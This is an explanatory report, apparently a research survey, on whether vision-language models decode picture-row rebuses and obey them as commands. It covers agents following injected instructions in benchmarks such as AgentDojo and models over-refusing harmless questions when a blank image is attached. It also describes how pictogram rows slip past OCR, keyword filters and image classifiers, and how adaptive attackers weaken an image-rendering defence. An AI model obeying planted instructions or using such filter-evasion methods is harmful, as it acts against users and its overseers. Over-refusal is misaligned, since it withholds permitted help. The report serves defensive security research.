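In one example, the letters M and A are inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash had identified this layout, but its candidate answer was "man-in-the-moon". That earned 0 for the answer and 0.5 for each of the other two terms, or 0.33 overall. The model then sounded out "M A in E" and settled on "Maine", which raised the score to 1.

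Models often found improvements but didn't keep them. GPT-5.5 dropped 3 of the 39 it found (7.7%), while Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of 1,084 (60.2%). Reasoning texts that pointed out a conflict also often contained no effective revision afterwards (32.7% to 66.9% of them, depending on the model).

However, a model can find a missing clue and reach a better state, with a higher score, but still have the wrong answer. The researchers compared each model's first preferred answer with its final one and found that models rarely abandoned a right answer, so what they drop is mostly partial progress. Qwen 3.8 Max abandoned the right answer on 6 of the 101 puzzles where it started with one, and corrected 23 of the 101 where it started with a wrong one. Doubao abandoned 2 of its 113 right first answers.

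The labels are also uncertain, since AI models did much of the annotation. When Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5 independently annotated 50 reasoning texts, they agreed on individual events with an F1 of 76.7%. Written reasoning may also leave out readings that influenced the model internally.

One experiment suggests that earlier reasoning makes a model more likely to keep a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues took 44 puzzles on which Qwen 3.8 Max had detected a conflict but had the wrong candidate answer. They removed its earlier reasoning and left the image, the task and a summary of the evidence. The model then kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of cases, compared with 47.7% when the earlier reasoning was included. Correct answers rose only from 11.4% to 15.9%, so the model mostly switched to a different wrong answer.

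A model that gives a wrong final answer to a picture instruction may still have considered the hidden sentence and then dropped it. A tester who records only final answers would count that as a failure to decode, even though a small change in the prompt might lead the model to keep the sentence next time.

### Differences between languages

*EYE-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,343 puzzles with English, Persian, Arabic or cross-lingual solutions. In a cross-lingual puzzle, the picture suggests something in English but the answer is in Persian. The images are crowded scenes in which the model must work out which details are clues, so they are harder to parse than a row of separate icons.

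Each model saw the puzzles under four conditions. The basic prompt gave the length of the answer. The other versions added three solved examples, allowed up to three attempts, or revealed a quarter of the letters. The best exact-match score in each language, across six models and all four conditions, was:

| Answers | Puzzles | Best score | Model and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 | 60.27% | Grok 4.1 Fast, some letters revealed |
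| Persian | 671 | 43.03% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, some letters revealed |
| Cross-lingual | 322 | 29.15% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, some letters revealed |
| Arabic | 50 | 19.15% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved examples |

Part of this gap may come from differences between the puzzles rather than the languages. The Persian and cross-lingual puzzles come from a mobile game, while the researchers wrote the English and Arabic ones and made the pictures with image generators. Comparing English with Arabic is therefore fairer, and that gap is the largest in the table. But there are only 50 Arabic puzzles, so one more right answer raises the score by about two percentage points.

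NVIDIA's picture of a trash can should work in more languages than its picture of a cat, because the cat picture relies on an English word. Najar and colleagues didn't separate puzzles that depend on sound from those that depend on what a picture shows, so their results can't confirm this.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Some models appear in more than one study, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the puzzles. These are the percentages of puzzles they solved. The RebusBench figures are for prompts that included one solved example.

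| Model | One study | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gritsevskiy and colleagues: 41.7% | *Puzzled by Puzzles*: 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *Puzzled by Puzzles*: 19.3% | Guo and colleagues: 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | *Puzzled by Puzzles*: 3.0% | *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight*: 5.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Gritsevskiy and colleagues: 1.5% | *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight*: 1.2% |

The small open models score close to zero on every benchmark that includes them. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did slightly better on RebusBench than on the set where o3 reached 54.6%, so the difference between those two headline results comes mostly from which models were tested.

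GPT-4o's score, by contrast, more than halved from one set to the other. Gritsevskiy and colleagues told models the category of each answer, which probably helped. A solver who knows the answer is a town in Massachusetts has only a few hundred names to consider.

Other studies also found that information about the answer or the picture helps more than advice on how to solve the puzzle. In *EYE-Q*, revealing a quarter of the letters raised average accuracy from 11.5% to 18.1%. Guo and colleagues gave three models written facts about the image's contents, which raised their accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. Adding a hint about the method then changed accuracy by +5, +1 and −2 points. In *Puzzled by Puzzles*, telling o4-mini which skills a puzzle required added only 1.6 points.

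A well-chosen list of written facts indicates which details matter, so it could help a model that detects all the details in an image but doesn't pick out the relevant ones. The gains from written facts therefore don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that captions could replace images with little loss in performance.

Guo and colleagues removed puzzles they considered too easy, which lowers models' scores by design. For example, a model that solves 90% of the easier half of a set and 30% of the harder half would score 60% on the full set, but only 30% with the easier half removed. The researchers don't report how the models did on the rejected puzzles, so the actual effect is unknown.

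Four of the models in the comparison, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3, ran with reasoning switched off and scored between 14.2% and 27.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 105 characters of reasoning per puzzle, compared with about 19,200 for Kimi K3, which solved 48.2%. The four models' low scores are a poor guide to what they could do with reasoning on.

The scoring method can also change how models rank. In *Puzzled by Puzzles*, o3 leads o4-mini by more than 6 points on exact match, but o4-mini came out slightly ahead, 55.6% to 54.6%, when GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the solution. A judge can accept harmless differences in wording, but it can also hide real differences. On RebusBench, LLaVA-1.5 solved 1.2% of the puzzles exactly and Qwen 2.5 32B solved 7.4%, yet their average similarity scores were almost identical, at 0.149 and 0.148 out of 1.

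Neither rule quite suits commands. Exact matching would mark "erase the file" wrong if the answer were "delete the file", even though the two commands have the same effect. A lenient judge might accept "delete the folder" because it is similar in meaning, but that command would do something quite different.

### From puzzle scores to picture commands

None of these six studies tests commands, and none reports how often a model follows an instruction made only of pictograms. Their scores bear on the first of three steps. For a particular row of pictures, the chance that a model carries out the intended action is:

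P(action) = P(decodes) × P(obeys, if it decodes) × P(acts, if it obeys)

Suppose a model decodes a row 65% of the time, roughly the best result for symbolic substitution. If it treated the decoded sentence as an instruction in 20% of those cases, and then completed the action 50% of the time, it would carry out the instruction in 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6.5% of all cases. The 20% and 50% figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

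Puzzle scores may also overestimate or underestimate the first factor. They could be too low because puzzle writers aim to make people think, while someone who wants a model to understand a picture would choose the plainest icons available. An average of 65% can include some rows that a model almost always reads correctly and others it never does. An attacker needs only one row that works, and can test it on the same model beforehand.

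However, benchmark scores may overstate how reliably models decode a rebus on a web page, because a benchmark prompt identifies the image as a puzzle and a web page doesn't. A coding task could partly offset this by narrowing the possible readings, much as a category hint does.

A low score also doesn't make a model safe, because an incorrect reading can still be an instruction. If a row of pictures means "print the file" and the model reads it as "send the file", a benchmark records a wrong answer, but an agent with email access might send the file.

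## When a decoded sentence is treated as an instruction

A model that reads a row of pictures as "delete the file" can report the sentence, ignore it or try to delete the file. The right response depends partly on where the pictures came from. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and then tool output, such as a fetched web page. The model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, so it shouldn't follow a row of pictures that an attacker planted on a page.

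Uploaded pictures are less clear-cut because they arrive with the user's own message. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule from the first edition of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour (May 2024). By default, models had to assume that images and file attachments contained untrusted data and treat any instructions in them as information. Under that rule, a model that receives the printer, the wave and the globe without any request could explain what they mean, but shouldn't write the program.

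### The chance of an unwanted action

Multiplying the chances of decoding, obeying and acting assumes that the model receives the whole row, which may not happen if an agent takes only a page's text or crops the image. Including the chance of receiving it gives:

P(unwanted action) = P(receives) × P(decodes | receives) × P(obeys | decodes) × P(acts | obeys)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases that passed the step before it. In an example with invented numbers, an agent receives the whole row on 95% of its visits to a page and decodes it correctly in 70% of those cases. It treats 10% of the sentences it decodes correctly as instructions, and completes the action in half of its attempts. The result is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.033, or about 33 unwanted actions in 1,000 visits. Restricting the agent's tools would lower the last factor without changing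 the others.

The formula also helps a tester interpret a failed attack. If the file is still there after a test, the model may have misread the pictures, read them and ignored them, or tried to delete the file without having permission. The model resisted the instruction only in the second case. A model that misread the pictures may read them correctly after an upgrade. In the example, raising the decoding rate from 70% to 95% raises the total to about 4.5%, even if the model is no more likely to obey what it reads.

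Web agents, which browse sites on a user's behalf, can start following an injected instruction without completing the attacker's goal. *AgentDrift* (2026) reports that injected instructions in the WASP benchmark diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records these stages separately. It logs whether an agent clicks an injected button or link, then checks whether the attacker's goal holds in the website's final state. It also checks whether the agent caused the harmful change but undid it before finishing.

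How often an attack succeeds also depends on its goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an attacker up to 64 attempts at each task. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that aimed to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%. For Kimi K2, the figures were 97.00% and 91.41%. We can't tell from these rates whether Sonnet 5 was less willing to obey instructions to change an application or worse at carrying them out.

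### Text and image instructions in conflict

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow text or image instructions when the two conflict. The test used 21 pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", or to answer in French or German. Each model received one instruction as text and the other as written words in an image, with no system prompt. The researchers swapped which instruction was in the image, varied whether the text or image came first, and ran each arrangement five times, for a total of 420 queries to each of six models.

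When a model received only one instruction, as either text or an image, it nearly always followed it. When given both, all six models followed the text more often, by ratios ranging from 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6. The Kimi-K2.6 figure is imprecise because a ratio near 300 in 420 queries means that only one answer followed the image.

Since the models could read and follow the images when given no other instruction, the difference must come from obeying rather than decoding. The experiment also suggests that models are much less likely to follow an image when another instruction competes with it. An image sent without any text is closer to the single-instruction condition, in which models almost always complied.

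### Turning untrusted text into images

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. It turns untrusted text into an image of the same words, not into pictograms, before the model reads it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. The defence keeps the user's request as text but converts the email into an image of black letters on a white background. The model can still read and summarise the email, but it is less likely to obey the hidden instruction when it appears in an image. In an agent, the defence converts the output of every tool, because the application generally can't tell which outputs an attacker controls. The system prompt and tool descriptions remain text.

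The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject combines four types of document with 14 unwanted tool calls, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the target tool, even with the wrong details. AgentDojo simulates longer tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and an attack succeeds only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal. DirectInject is therefore closer to measuring whether a model tries to obey the instruction, while AgentDojo is closer to measuring whether it carries the instruction out. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a fixed set of seven attack wordings.

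| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
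| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

Rendering the attacks as images never raised their success rate, but four models still followed them in roughly half or more of the DirectInject cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all of the attacks as text, so rendering could lower the success rate only slightly.

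On AgentDojo, the researchers also counted attempts at the harmful action that had wrong or missing details. With images, GPT-5.4 mini attempted the action in 12.3% of cases and completed it in 7.7% (about 63% of its attempts). With text, it completed about 90% of its attempts. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model miscopying details such as account numbers from the image, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

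Such errors also affect legitimate work. On 100 software-repair tasks, Kimi-K2.6 did equally well with text and images, but the success rate with images was 10 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 points lower for Claude Haiku 4.5. A code edit must match the existing line exactly, so one misread character can make it fail. Results on customer-service tasks fell by only about 1 to 2 points. Across the two kinds of task, images raised the cost of running the models by 26% to 55%.

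### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can change their wording when a defence blocks it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two automated methods to search for stronger attacks, and paid seven experienced red-teamers to work a total of 144 hours. The automated methods and the red-teamers could all develop attacks specifically for images. The researchers pooled the successful attacks, tried all of them on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked.

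The defence worked well on some models and barely at all on others. The success rate fell from 97.6% with text to 9.5% with images for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 77.8% to 40.0% for Kimi-K2.6, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 started below 20% and improved by just over 2 points each. The paper reports 45 cases for all six models, but the Claude and GPT figures match fractions of 42, the number of cases the human testers attempted. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

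Pictionary also did better than three existing defences in a smaller test with three models. It held attack success to 3.6%, while DataFilter, the best of the others, left it between 12.5% and 32.1%. But the test used the same three attack wordings against every defence, so the ranking might change if attackers tailored their wording to each one.

### Where the difference comes from

The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, in which developers mainly use text to teach models to follow instructions. This stage comes after a base model has learned to predict text from large amounts of data. During instruction tuning, images usually appear as things to describe or answer questions about, and rarely as sources of commands.

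To test this, they compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on DirectInject. Tuning raised attack success for Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from 0% to 4.8% with images. For InternVL3.5-1B, text attack success rose from 14.3% to 90.5%, while image attack success stayed at zero. The base version of InternVL3.5-38B already followed 50.0% of the text attacks but only 2.4% of the image attacks. Instruction tuning can therefore widen the gap between text and image attacks, but it can't be the only cause.

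In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on 12,379 harmless instructions written in images. This raised the success rate of image attacks by 13 to 19 percentage points, even though the training data contained no attacks. The researchers didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so part of the rise could come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions of any kind. Still, developers who train agents to work from screenshots may also be teaching them to follow instructions in images.

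Converting untrusted text to audio also made attacks less successful. On GPT-Audio-Mini, the success rate was 27.3% with text and 1.3% with audio, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus followed 50.5% of the attacks as text and 15.8% as audio. The protection therefore isn't specific to vision.

### From written words to pictograms

All of these experiments used written words, as text or in an image, rather than pictograms. The researchers exclude attacks designed as images from the threats that Pictionary addresses. A picture row on a web page is already an image, so the defence can't move it into a less trusted form.

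Models might obey pictograms even less than written words in an image, because a row of icons lacks the wording and grammar of a command. But decoding could remove some of this protection, because a reasoning model may write "print hello world" in its working text before deciding what to do. The instruction then exists as text that the model produced. A separate experiment would need to test whether models obey such a sentence as readily as one that arrives as text.

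### When rendering protects and when it doesn't

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the rendering defence on different tasks in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*. They took 191 English documents with questions about them and inserted one of three commands, which told the model to append a marker to its answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The system prompt told the model that the document was untrusted. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model carried out the command, first with text and then with page images.

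| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 → 4.5 | 61.6 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 0.0 |

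Models obeyed less often in every case when the command came as an image, but testing only one command could be badly misleading. Qwen seems well protected against appending and formatting commands, yet it replaced its answer in 78% of cases. Gemini shows the opposite pattern. These commands affect only the text of an answer, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' results for tool calls.

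Larger type and higher page resolution each raised the replacement command's success rate on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points. A defender could use small type at low resolution, but the model would then also answer legitimate questions less well. Even at the default settings, Qwen's score on questions that required two pieces of evidence was 62% of its score with text. Three of the other models lost nothing on such questions.

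The researchers then placed the commands on a separate page and gave the attacker up to eight attempts, each with a different version. With one attempt, the success rate for the appending command on Qwen was 37 points lower with images than with text, but with eight it was only 3 points lower. The gap also largely closed on Gemini for appending and formatting, but it remained significant on GPT-5-nano for all three commands. A defence that stops one version of an instruction may give little protection against an attacker who keeps trying others.

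### Reading a command without following it

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had read the commands they ignored. They asked each model to copy the inserted passage and, separately, to identify the requested action. When given page images, Gemini did both correctly for more than 90% of the append and format commands. When answering the document's question, however, it carried out only 37.78% of the append commands and 57.78% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano copied and identified more than half of these commands but carried out none.

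When Qwen had copied the command correctly from the image, it carried out none of the append commands and 3.70% of the format commands. These figures come close to directly measuring how often Qwen obeys a command it has decoded. A test that counted only successful attacks would make it look as though Qwen couldn't read the commands.

Copying tests can also wrongly suggest that a model missed a command. When the researchers asked Qwen to copy the replacement command from a text document, it obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases. These cases counted as failures to report the command, even though Qwen had clearly processed it. A tester who asks a model to decode a picture row should therefore check whether a wrong answer came from obeying the row's instruction.

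Converting an image back to text can undo much of the protection. When the researchers ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the transcripts as text, it carried out 41.80% of the append and format commands, compared with 1.11% when it received the images. An application that uses OCR to check an image should therefore avoid passing the transcript to the main model as ordinary text. The same concern would apply to a captioning tool that turned a row of pictures into a sentence, though the study doesn't cover that.

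Hiding the part of the image that contains the command may not work either. When the researchers stopped the rest of Qwen's network from drawing on the command's positions, the model no longer followed text commands but still followed image commands about as often as before. The encoder had already spread information about the image command to other patches on the same page. Blocking the whole page did stop the model from following image commands.

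### When the user asks for the puzzle to be solved

A user who writes "do what this puzzle says" has given the model permission to carry out the decoded sentence, while a user who asks "what does this puzzle say?" wants only the decoded sentence.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such permission with written commands. They kept the page unchanged and had the user either permit or prohibit the requested operation without restating it. With permission, Gemini carried out 100% of the append and format commands in both text and images, whereas it had followed few of those in images when the user prohibited them. Permission also made Qwen much more likely to follow commands in images. GPT-5-nano followed nearly all the permitted text commands but still far fewer of those in images.

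A request to solve a puzzle can therefore change the result even if the picture stays the same. In the invented example, if the user's permission raises the chance of obeying from 10% to 90%, the chance of the action rises from about 3% to about 30% (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5).

The action is then no longer a simple case of prompt injection, since the user asked for it. But a user who received the pictures from somebody else may have given permission without knowing what instruction the pictures contained. An agent could reduce that risk by stating the decoded sentence and asking the user to confirm it before acting.

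### Why obedience and refusal can both be weaker

Models obey images less. This may seem to contradict much of the work on VLM safety, which describes images as a way around refusals. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent that an image conveys.

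Zhang and colleagues point out that obedience, or treating something in the input as an order, is separate from refusal, or declining a request because its content is harmful. Both can be weaker with images. If a user asks in text for a response to an image, the model already has an instruction to engage with it, so the image's low authority matters far less than a failure to recognise harmful content.

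In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten models refused harmful images when each image came with the same neutral question. Depending on the model, refusal rates were 10% to 93% for pictures of harmful subjects and 62% to 100% for images containing harmful requests as written words. The models seem to rely heavily on readable text when deciding whether to refuse. The paper also reports an average of 88 internal units per model that contributed to refusing harmful text, but no more than nine for harmful images.

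This suggests that pictograms, which contain no readable text, could lead to fewer refusals than written words. But the evidence is indirect, because most of the pictures used to locate those units were photographs, and no test required a model to work out a sentence from icons.

Attaching an image can make a model refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the questions without the image and 63% with it, and two of the three other commercial models also refused far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models showed no such increase. A tester who compares a written request with a picture row should therefore also try the written request with a blank image, to separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of having any attachment.

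Refusing requests based on their content offers little protection against many commands an agent might receive. Deleting a file is an ordinary request when it comes from the owner, so its content gives a model no reason to refuse. The model has to determine whether the instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

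## What OCR, keyword filters and image classifiers see

Many applications check an input before the model receives it. The table shows the predicted output of five common checks on NVIDIA's printer, wave and globe pictures. The predictions are based on how each check works, since NVIDIA hasn't published results from running these pictures through any filter.

| Check | What it examines | Expected output |
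|---|---|---|
| OCR | Shapes that look like characters | An empty string or a few stray marks |
| Keyword filter | The OCR string | No match |
| Text-only guard model | The OCR string | A verdict on an empty string |
| Image classifier | Prohibited things in the picture | None found |
| Captioning model | Objects in the picture | "A printer, a person waving and a globe" |

None of these outputs contains the sentence "print hello world".

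### From image to string to verdict

OCR software finds regions that resemble characters, matches the shapes in them to letters, digits and punctuation marks, and returns the result as a string. The three pictures contain no writing, but the software may misread an outline as a character. It might return a dash for the edge of the paper tray, or the letter O for the globe.

The result also depends on the settings. Tesseract, a free OCR program, often returns either nothing or nonsense on complex images, according to one tutorial. PyImageSearch's *Tesseract Page Segmentation Modes (PSMs) Explained* (2021) says that the setting for page layout can greatly affect Tesseract's accuracy. In the forum thread *How to prevern Tesseract from interpreting noise as characters*, Zdenko Podobny ran a sample image in 2024, got no recognised words, and suggested that the original user's settings were the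 problem. The same picture row could therefore produce an empty string in one application and stray marks in another.

A keyword filter then searches this empty string. The AWS guide *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a word filter that blocks exact matches with words or phrases the developer has listed. The row passes even if "print" is on the list, because the string has no words to match. A text-only guard model could consider a sentence's meaning rather than its exact words, but it receives the same empty string.

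Better filtering of the string can't solve this. Suppose OCR returns an empty string for the hello-world row, for a trash can next to a document, and for a photo of a beach. For an image x, the filter's verdict is some function g of the OCR output:

verdict(x) = g(OCR(x))

If OCR(x₁) = OCR(x₂), then g returns the same result for both images. The filter must therefore pass all three images or block all three, even with a longer word list or a more capable text model.

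### Why "no text found" doesn't mean "safe"

OCR can also return an empty string for an image that contains words. Martisius (2021), in *Tesseract unable to recognize simple text when image is closely cropped*, reported that Tesseract printed "Empty page!!" for a closely cropped image of the word "Hello" but read the word correctly after he added a border. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that an image contains no writing, and it doesn't show what the pictures mean.

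An application's log should distinguish at least three outcomes:

- OCR found text, and the keyword filter found no match.
- OCR ran and found no text.
- OCR failed or never ran.

The keyword filter had text to check only in the first case. If the application records all three as "safe", an investigator can't tell which images the filter checked.

A filter's log can mislead even when OCR finds text. If OCR returns only the "TXT" printed on a document icon, the log shows that the filter examined some text, but the command came from the trash can beside it, which OCR didn't extract. A more accurate entry would be "no listed words in the extracted text".

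Blocking every image without text would be impractical, because most ordinary photos contain none. An application could instead record such images as "not judged" and, when one might lead to a tool call, send it to a check that interprets the whole row.

Moderation scores can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists violence as covering both text and images, but some other categories cover only text. *OpenAI Moderation API*, a third-party guide that reproduces OpenAI's categories, lists harassment as text-only and explains that image-only requests get a score of 0 in such categories. That zero means the service didn't assess the image for harassment, but a developer could easily mistake it for a finding that the image was harmless. OpenAI tells developers that their application needs to account for which categories apply to each kind of input.

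Settings can also leave gaps. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, text filtering is on by default, but developers must turn on image filtering themselves. If an image contains text, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words. The guide lists prompt-attack detection for images as generally available in four regions, but its sample code turns it on only for text, so a developer who copied the sample would have an image filter that didn't check for prompt attacks.

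### Typed emoji and pictured icons

A text filter can extract much more information from the same row if the sender types it as emoji. Unicode gives each emoji a number and a standard name. The names here are "PRINTER", "WAVING HAND SIGN" and, for one of the globes, "EARTH GLOBE EUROPE-AFRICA". A filter can look up each number and replace the emoji with its name.

The filter has to allow for variants, because a rule that matched only one exact sequence of codes would miss many rows that look almost the same to a person. Unicode has separate Earth globes for different parts of the world, and a skin tone adds another character after the waving hand. The printer is often followed by an invisible character that selects its colour version.

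The emoji names "printer, waving hand, globe" still don't spell out the command, and a keyword filter that looks for the whole word "print" wouldn't match them. However, a text-only guard model would receive all three clues and might work out the command. When the same emoji arrive as a picture, an OCR program that recognises only ordinary characters misses them, so the guard model doesn't receive the clues.

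### Image classifiers and literal captions

An image classifier examines the picture itself, so it can work without text, but it looks for only what its developers built it to find. AWS lists six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The insults category includes offensive hand gestures, but a friendly wave isn't offensive. A printer, a waving person and a globe also match the other categories poorly.

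Prompt attacks seem a closer match, since AWS defines them as prompts intended to bypass a model's safety measures or override the developer's instructions. But a request to print "hello world" does neither by itself. Even a classifier that decoded the row correctly would need information about who sent it and what the application allowed to identify an attack.

Splitting the row makes the task even harder. If a classifier processes each picture separately, it receives a printer in one request, a waving person in another and a globe in a third. Even if it labels every picture correctly, it cannot detect that together they form a command.

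Captioning the image produces text that a keyword filter or a text-only guard model can examine. But a literal caption like the one in the table contains neither "hello" nor an instruction. A filter that searches for parts of words would find "print" inside "printer", but it would also flag every photo whose caption mentions a printer.

Experiments with other kinds of injection suggest that text detectors perform poorly when a caption contains no explicit instruction. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five text detectors on 298 captions that a model had generated from images altered by an attacker. Two human annotators agreed that 94 of these captions contained explicit instructions. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction, detected 40.4% of those 94 but none of the other 204. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, did best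 on the other 204, detecting 17 (8.3%).

The attacker had altered those images with computed pixel changes, so the figures don't measure how often detectors would miss a row of icons. They show that converting an image to text isn't enough if the detector relies on the wording of a command. When the researchers rewrote some malicious posts to remove explicit instructions but keep the intent, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. Their main results give 60.7% for the same detector on this type of post, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though the direction is plausible.

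### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

All these failures arise because the filter and the protected model interpret the same input differently. OCR returns characters, a classifier returns categories, and a literal caption lists objects. The model's internal representations link pictures to words, so it can relate the objects to one another and to the user's request, then act on the resulting sentence, which no filter has examined.

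*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, ACL 2025) studied a related problem in image generators. Each generated image combined a scene with a written sign. The scene and the words could each be harmless alone but hateful, dangerous, fraudulent or pornographic together. The study tested whether common filters could detect these combinations.

The researchers tested the text filters on 1,400 harmful prompts and 5,600 harmless ones. They made the harmless prompts by removing either the scene or the words from each harmful prompt, or by replacing one of them so that the combination was no longer harmful. Because 80% of the prompts were harmless, a filter that let everything through would score 80% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

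| Text filter | Hate speech | Physical harm | Fraud | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Word blocklists | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Semantic similarity (BERT score) | 79.5 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.0 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.8 |

The semantic similarity filter compares a prompt with descriptions of forbidden content, while Vicuna and GPT-3.5 classify prompts using three examples. Of the filters, only OpenAI's moderation service beat the do-nothing rule, by at most 0.3 percentage points.

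Accuracy is not a good measure of how many harmful prompts a filter catches. If c is the share of harmful prompts it catches and f is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly blocks, then:

Accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − f) + 0.2 × c

The moderation service could have scored its 80.3% by catching just 1.5% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocking none. A filter that caught 60% but wrongly blocked 20% of the harmless prompts would score only 76%. Any score below 80% means that the filter wrongly blocked more prompts than it correctly caught. This is true of GPT-3.5, but it may still have caught as many harmful prompts as the others, or more.

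More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. Liu, Lai and colleagues gave 14 worked examples to Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's o1 and tried several ways of prompting the models to reason. Accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 73.9%. A safety classifier trained on examples made for this problem reached 80.0%. If the test set had the same mix of prompts, letting everything through would also have scored 80.0%.

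The researchers then tested three classifiers on 9,800 generated images, of which 44.7% were harmful. The harmful share varied by category, so the first row below gives the accuracy of either passing every image or blocking every image, whichever was higher.

| Image classifier | Hate speech | Physical harm | Fraud | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better simple rule | 59.9 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
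| Q16 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| MHSC | 58.9 | 44.8 | 59.6 | 64.7 |
| NSFW checker | 57.7 | 42.9 | 55.6 | 65.2 |

Q16, which uses CLIP to recognise inappropriate images, beat the simple rules in every category, but by no more than 5.1 points. The other two beat them only for pornography. GPT-4o labelled the images as harmful or not, and it agreed with human labels on only 74.3% of a sample of 482, so differences of a few points could partly reflect labelling errors.

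Commercial image generators had similar trouble. When the researchers submitted 44 of the hate speech prompts to three services, Midjourney rejected none, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%.

This is good evidence that separate checks on words and pictures can miss harm that depends on both. It is weaker evidence about picture instructions, because every image was meant to contain written words and the harm came from the content rather than from who gave an order.

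A filter may also need the user's request to judge an instruction. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, point out that a classifier given only the OCR text can't tell whether that text conflicts with what the user asked for. For example, a button that says "change delivery address" is useful if the user asked the agent to change the address, but suspicious if the user only asked it to check an order's status. The OCR string is the same in both cases, so a filter that receives only that string must give the same verdict.

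### What OCR still catches

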